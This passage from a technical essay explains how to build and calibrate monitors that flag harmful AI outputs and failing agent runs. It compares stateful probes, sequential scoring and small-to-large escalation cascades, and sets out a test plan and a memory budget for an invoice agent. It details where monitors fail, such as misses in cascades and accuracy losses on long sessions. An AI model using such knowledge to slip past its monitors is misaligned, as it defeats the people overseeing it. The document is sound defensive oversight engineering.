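This rule keeps the false-alarm rate below α on average over all the samples the builder might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still give a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate below α with a chosen confidence. In the simplest case, the threshold flags none of the *n* clean outputs. If the true rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no alarm would be below 0.99^*n*, which is less than 5% once *n* reaches 299. For a limit of 0.1%, *n* must reach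 2,995. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces such minimum sample sizes to Neyman-Pearson classification, an older method for finding the best detection rate at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance.

Both versions assume that the calibration outputs resemble the later ones. Since false alarms increase with length, the builder should calibrate on outputs as long as those the monitor will read.

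A good ranking score doesn't guarantee useful alarms either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that Huang and colleagues had already found this for monitors learned from agent runs. A monitor that gives its highest scores to 1% of clean outputs and ranks everything else perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.99. But with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, it would catch no harmful outputs, because they all score below those clean ones.

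### Does more memory improve detection?

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba compared three versions of a monitor they built to read a model's activations. The first judges each token's activations separately and keeps no state. The second adds moving averages of the activations at several speeds. The third uses a GRU, a small recurrent network with gates like those of an LSTM. With Qwen3.5-9B, the moving averages take about 99 KB per conversation and the GRU state about 1.7 KB.

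The table gives average F1 scores on public test sets for two monitored models.

| Test | Monitored model | No state | Moving averages | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Qwen3-8B | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.830 |
| Harmful prompts | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Harmful responses | Qwen3-8B | 0.815 | 0.858 | 0.845 |
| Harmful responses | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.795 | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| Prompts about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Qwen3-8B | 0.708 | 0.747 | 0.704 |
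| Prompts about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.833 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

Adding a state helped by 3 to 6.5 points on responses and made little difference on ordinary prompts. On the specialised prompts, the stateless version was the best for one model by over four points. More memory did not always give better results, since the GRU beat the moving averages on Qwen3.5-9B's responses with less than a fiftieth of their state. Extra parameters don't explain the GRU's gain over the stateless version there, because it had about half as many weights.

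Keeping a state also reduced false alarms a little. On harmless requests and replies chosen to look suspicious, the stateless version wrongly flagged 6.4% of responses with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 4.4% for the GRU and 4.2% for the moving averages. On ordinary harmless conversations, all versions flagged between 2.3% and 2.8% of responses. These rates are far too high for long agent runs. If a run consisted of 100 such responses and the errors were independent, a monitor with a 2.3% false alarm rate would flag 90% of clean runs.

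These tests are of little use for judging how well a monitor detects evidence scattered over a long output, because most of the harm was visible early. Of the unsafe responses that the versions with a state caught, 86.3% triggered the alarm within the first tenth of the response.

Schirmer and colleagues compared their single threshold, which they call CRC, with a method called e-valuator that uses the whole series of scores. At each step, e-valuator estimates how much likelier the scores so far are in a failing output than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. It needs a separately trained classifier for every step. The paper shows its main results in charts, but DeepLearning.AI's article *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives approximate values for a false-alarm limit of 20%:

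| Test | Caught by CRC | Caught by e-valuator | Share of output before CRC's alarm | Share of output before e-valuator's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Wrong maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful single responses (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations (Anthropic Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

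The latest score alone did as well as the series of scores on three of the four tests, but the series caught far more on the fourth, the conversations. CRC's alarms came earlier on that test, but the average alarm time covers only the outputs each method caught, and CRC may have caught mainly the obvious ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because even the stateless version in each uses information from the earlier text. PGuard reads activations, which depend on everything in the model's context, and the model that supplies CRC's scores rereads the conversation or solution at every step. Both studies therefore measure only what a state adds to a score that already reflects the earlier text.

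How much combining scores helps seems to depend on how good the scores are. For FineHarm, Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained on that data set to score harm token by token, which left almost nothing to gain from combining scores. For the conversations, they used a general safety classifier, and combining its weaker scores helped. This fits the theory of accumulating evidence, but it rests on a single data set.

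A better score can matter more than a longer memory. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model for Mistral's maths solutions with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%. A builder who can improve only one of the two should usually improve the score. But all these false-alarm limits are much too loose for an agent that works unattended, and the ranking of the methods could change at a limit of 0.1%.

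### Tests on longer runs

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task on longer records, in which a language model receives the log of a failed agent run and has to name the earliest step that caused the failure. The accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on the longest, while the new method, TrajDebug, stayed above 20%. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a longer run has more steps to choose from and more minor errors that could be mistaken for the cause.

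TrajDebug keeps the task and the current step in full, summarises the two previous steps, and keeps only brief notes on everything older. Truncating the older text instead of summarising it lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 20.0% on customer-service runs and from 24.4% to 15.1% on coding runs. These drops mainly show that the rest of the method depends on the summaries, because the same language model with truncated text and none of TrajDebug's other steps scored 42.8% and 17.4%. The notes grow with the run, so the memory is not bounded.

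In 50 failed runs, the study's annotators found 331 errors other than the one that caused each failure, and the agents later repaired 205 of them. A monitor that stops the agent at every error would therefore mostly interrupt it for errors it was going to repair anyway. The monitor could instead keep one bit for each unrepaired error, clear the bit after a repair, and raise the alarm only if the error remains unrepaired for too long or the agent is about to take an irreversible step.

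*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) varied length more directly. Seven language models monitored a service with several customers. Each model received two runs of the same request, with another customer's private data changed between them, and had to flag any difference in the value the assistant stated. The agent sessions had between two and 64 turns, and the value appeared in the middle.

Two of the seven models lost up to 39 percentage points as the sessions grew, while the other five stayed level or gained up to nine. The average declined smoothly, though no single model followed that pattern. Xu adds that nothing in the short-session results predicted which models would fail. The models include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer ones may do better, but a builder still has to test the model that will do the monitoring.

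Lack of memory can't explain these failures. Each field had only four possible values, so a program that received the stated values as labels would need two bits to remember a field's value from the first run to the second.

### Letting a small monitor call a larger one

Storing text takes few resources but rereading it takes many, so a monitor can store the text and reread it only when there is a reason to. A small monitor reads everything, and if it flags an output as suspicious, a larger model examines the stored text and decides whether to raise the alarm. If the small monitor uses *c*₁ units of compute per output, the larger model uses *c*₂ per output it examines, and the small monitor flags a share *q* of outputs, the average compute per output is *c*₁ + *qc*₂.

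In one design by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the small monitor used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of exchanges. By the formula, the pair uses 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the large monitor on everything. The small monitor accounts for 77% of that, so reducing its compute is the best way to save more. In their final system, a linear probe does the first check, and a probe and a separate classifier together do the second. This reduced compute by another factor of eight. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

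The design with two language models resisted attack about as well as a single classifier that read every exchange. People paid to break it found 0.0088 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.0089 for the single classifier. These rates come from only five and two weaknesses, and the target questions changed between tests, so the comparison is rough.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold and flags those it scores above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another setting also beat Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, so it can have sent Gemini only about 2% of prompts if they were of typical length.

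When a larger model checks only the responses that a small monitor flags, it can't catch anything the monitor lets through. Lin and colleagues tested PGuard with a larger model behind it. The larger model cut false alarms by about three quarters, from 0.215% of harmless responses to 0.056%. On a set of attacks, the share of harmful responses caught stayed at 86.4%. That is consistent with 19 out of 22, so the test was small.

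The builder should therefore set the small monitor's threshold to limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues' rule also works here, with harmful outputs replacing clean ones and misses replacing false alarms. To keep misses below 1% on average, the builder needs at least 99 harmful outputs, all of which the small monitor must escalate. The builder then sets the larger model's threshold to limit the whole system's false alarms.

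The published escalation rates are for single prompts or exchanges, and a long output has many more points at which the monitor can escalate. If the small monitor escalates 8% of the 1,000-token pieces of a million-token output, the larger model runs 80 times. It would read about 40 million tokens in total if it read the whole output so far each time, compared with at most 1.6 million if it read only the latest 20,000.

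### A test plan

The part of a monitor that follows an exact rule can be tested without statistics. For example, a three-state automaton can check the rule that no deletion may come before an approval, and a program with two bits of memory has at most four states. Together they have at most seven states, so if the program ever gives a wrong verdict, it does so on some stream of at most six events. With three kinds of event, there are only 1,093 such streams, including the empty one, and a computer can try them all instantly. This argument fails if the program uses a clock or any other hidden state.

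Labels, probes and language models need tests on recorded outputs:

1. Insert the pattern into clean recordings of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, taking care that the insertion itself isn't conspicuous.
2. At each length, put the pattern near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. Also put it across every boundary the monitor has, such as the edge of a window or the point where the agent summarises its earlier work.
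3. If the pattern has several parts, vary the distance between them while keeping the total length fixed. The tests of language-model judges in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* did not separate the two.
4. Include harmless outputs with the same parts in a permitted order, such as an approval followed by a deletion.
5. Run the monitor on long clean outputs that it has not seen during training or calibration. Short outputs joined together are a poor substitute, because a real run stays on one subject and its false alarms cluster.
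6. Fix the threshold before the test, and report misses and false alarms per output, separately for each length.
7. Repeat the test with a version that has more memory, or that rereads the whole text.

With 100 outputs for each combination, a measured detection rate of 95% is compatible with true rates from about 89% to 98%. Differences of two or three points between combinations therefore mean little.

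The last step shows whether memory limits the monitor. If detection falls as the parts of the pattern get farther apart and the version with more memory doesn't show the same decline, the state is too small. If both versions miss the same outputs, the cause is more likely a wrong label or a weak score, and more memory wouldn't help.

### A budget for one agent

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices and files. A run has up to a million tokens, 50,000 sentences and 10,000 payments, and the company accepts an unnecessary interruption in at most 1% of clean runs. The monitor has to detect four patterns:

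| Pattern | Method | State | Share of clean runs it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deletion before any approval | Automaton that reads the log | 2 bits | 0 |
| An invoice paid twice | List of the 64-bit invoice numbers paid so far | 640,000 bits | 0 |
| A rise in wrong sentences from 1% to 5% | Running sum (CUSUM) | 9 bits | 0.25% |
| Help with a cyberattack in some passage | Probe with a moving average, then a language model that reads the latest 20,000 tokens | 340,032 bits | 0.75% |

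The first two monitors are exact, so they raise no false alarms as long as the log is correct. The other two patterns can therefore split the full 1% allowance for false alarms. Their combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of their shares, even if their errors are related.

The eight-bit running sum for the rise in wrong sentences, with its alarm at 240, averages more than three million sentences between false alarms. That allows a false alarm in up to about 1.7% of runs, which is over the limit for all four patterns together. Raising the alarm to 280 multiplies the average interval by about e^(40 × 0.0481), or 6.8, to more than 20 million sentences, and lowers the upper bound from 1.7% to 0.25% of runs. The monitor then has 281 states, which take nine bits instead of eight, and the average delay rises from about 280 sentences to about 330.

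For the cyberattack pattern, suppose the probe escalates 50 times in a typical clean run. The language model then reads about a million tokens in total, as much as the agent wrote. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 0.75% per run however its errors cluster, the model can be wrong on at most 0.015% of those escalations. The builder can instead test the complete system on whole runs. If it flags none of 398 clean runs, its true false-positive rate is below 0.75% with 95% confidence.

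The total state is 980,043 bits, or about 123 KB. For one agent, the company gains nothing by deleting the full text, and keeping it lets the language model look further back when necessary. For 10,000 agents at once, the state takes 1.2 GB and the full text takes 21 GB. Even the full text fits on one server, so the reason to keep only the latest 20,000 tokens is more likely a limit on retention than cost.

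Nearly all the memory goes to the invoice list and the recent text. A Bloom filter would reduce the list from 80 KB to 36 KB, but its expected 0.01 false alarms per run would use up the 1%. The company could avoid these false alarms by checking each of the filter's matches against its payment records, but if those records are available during the run, the monitor can look up every invoice there and doesn't need a list.
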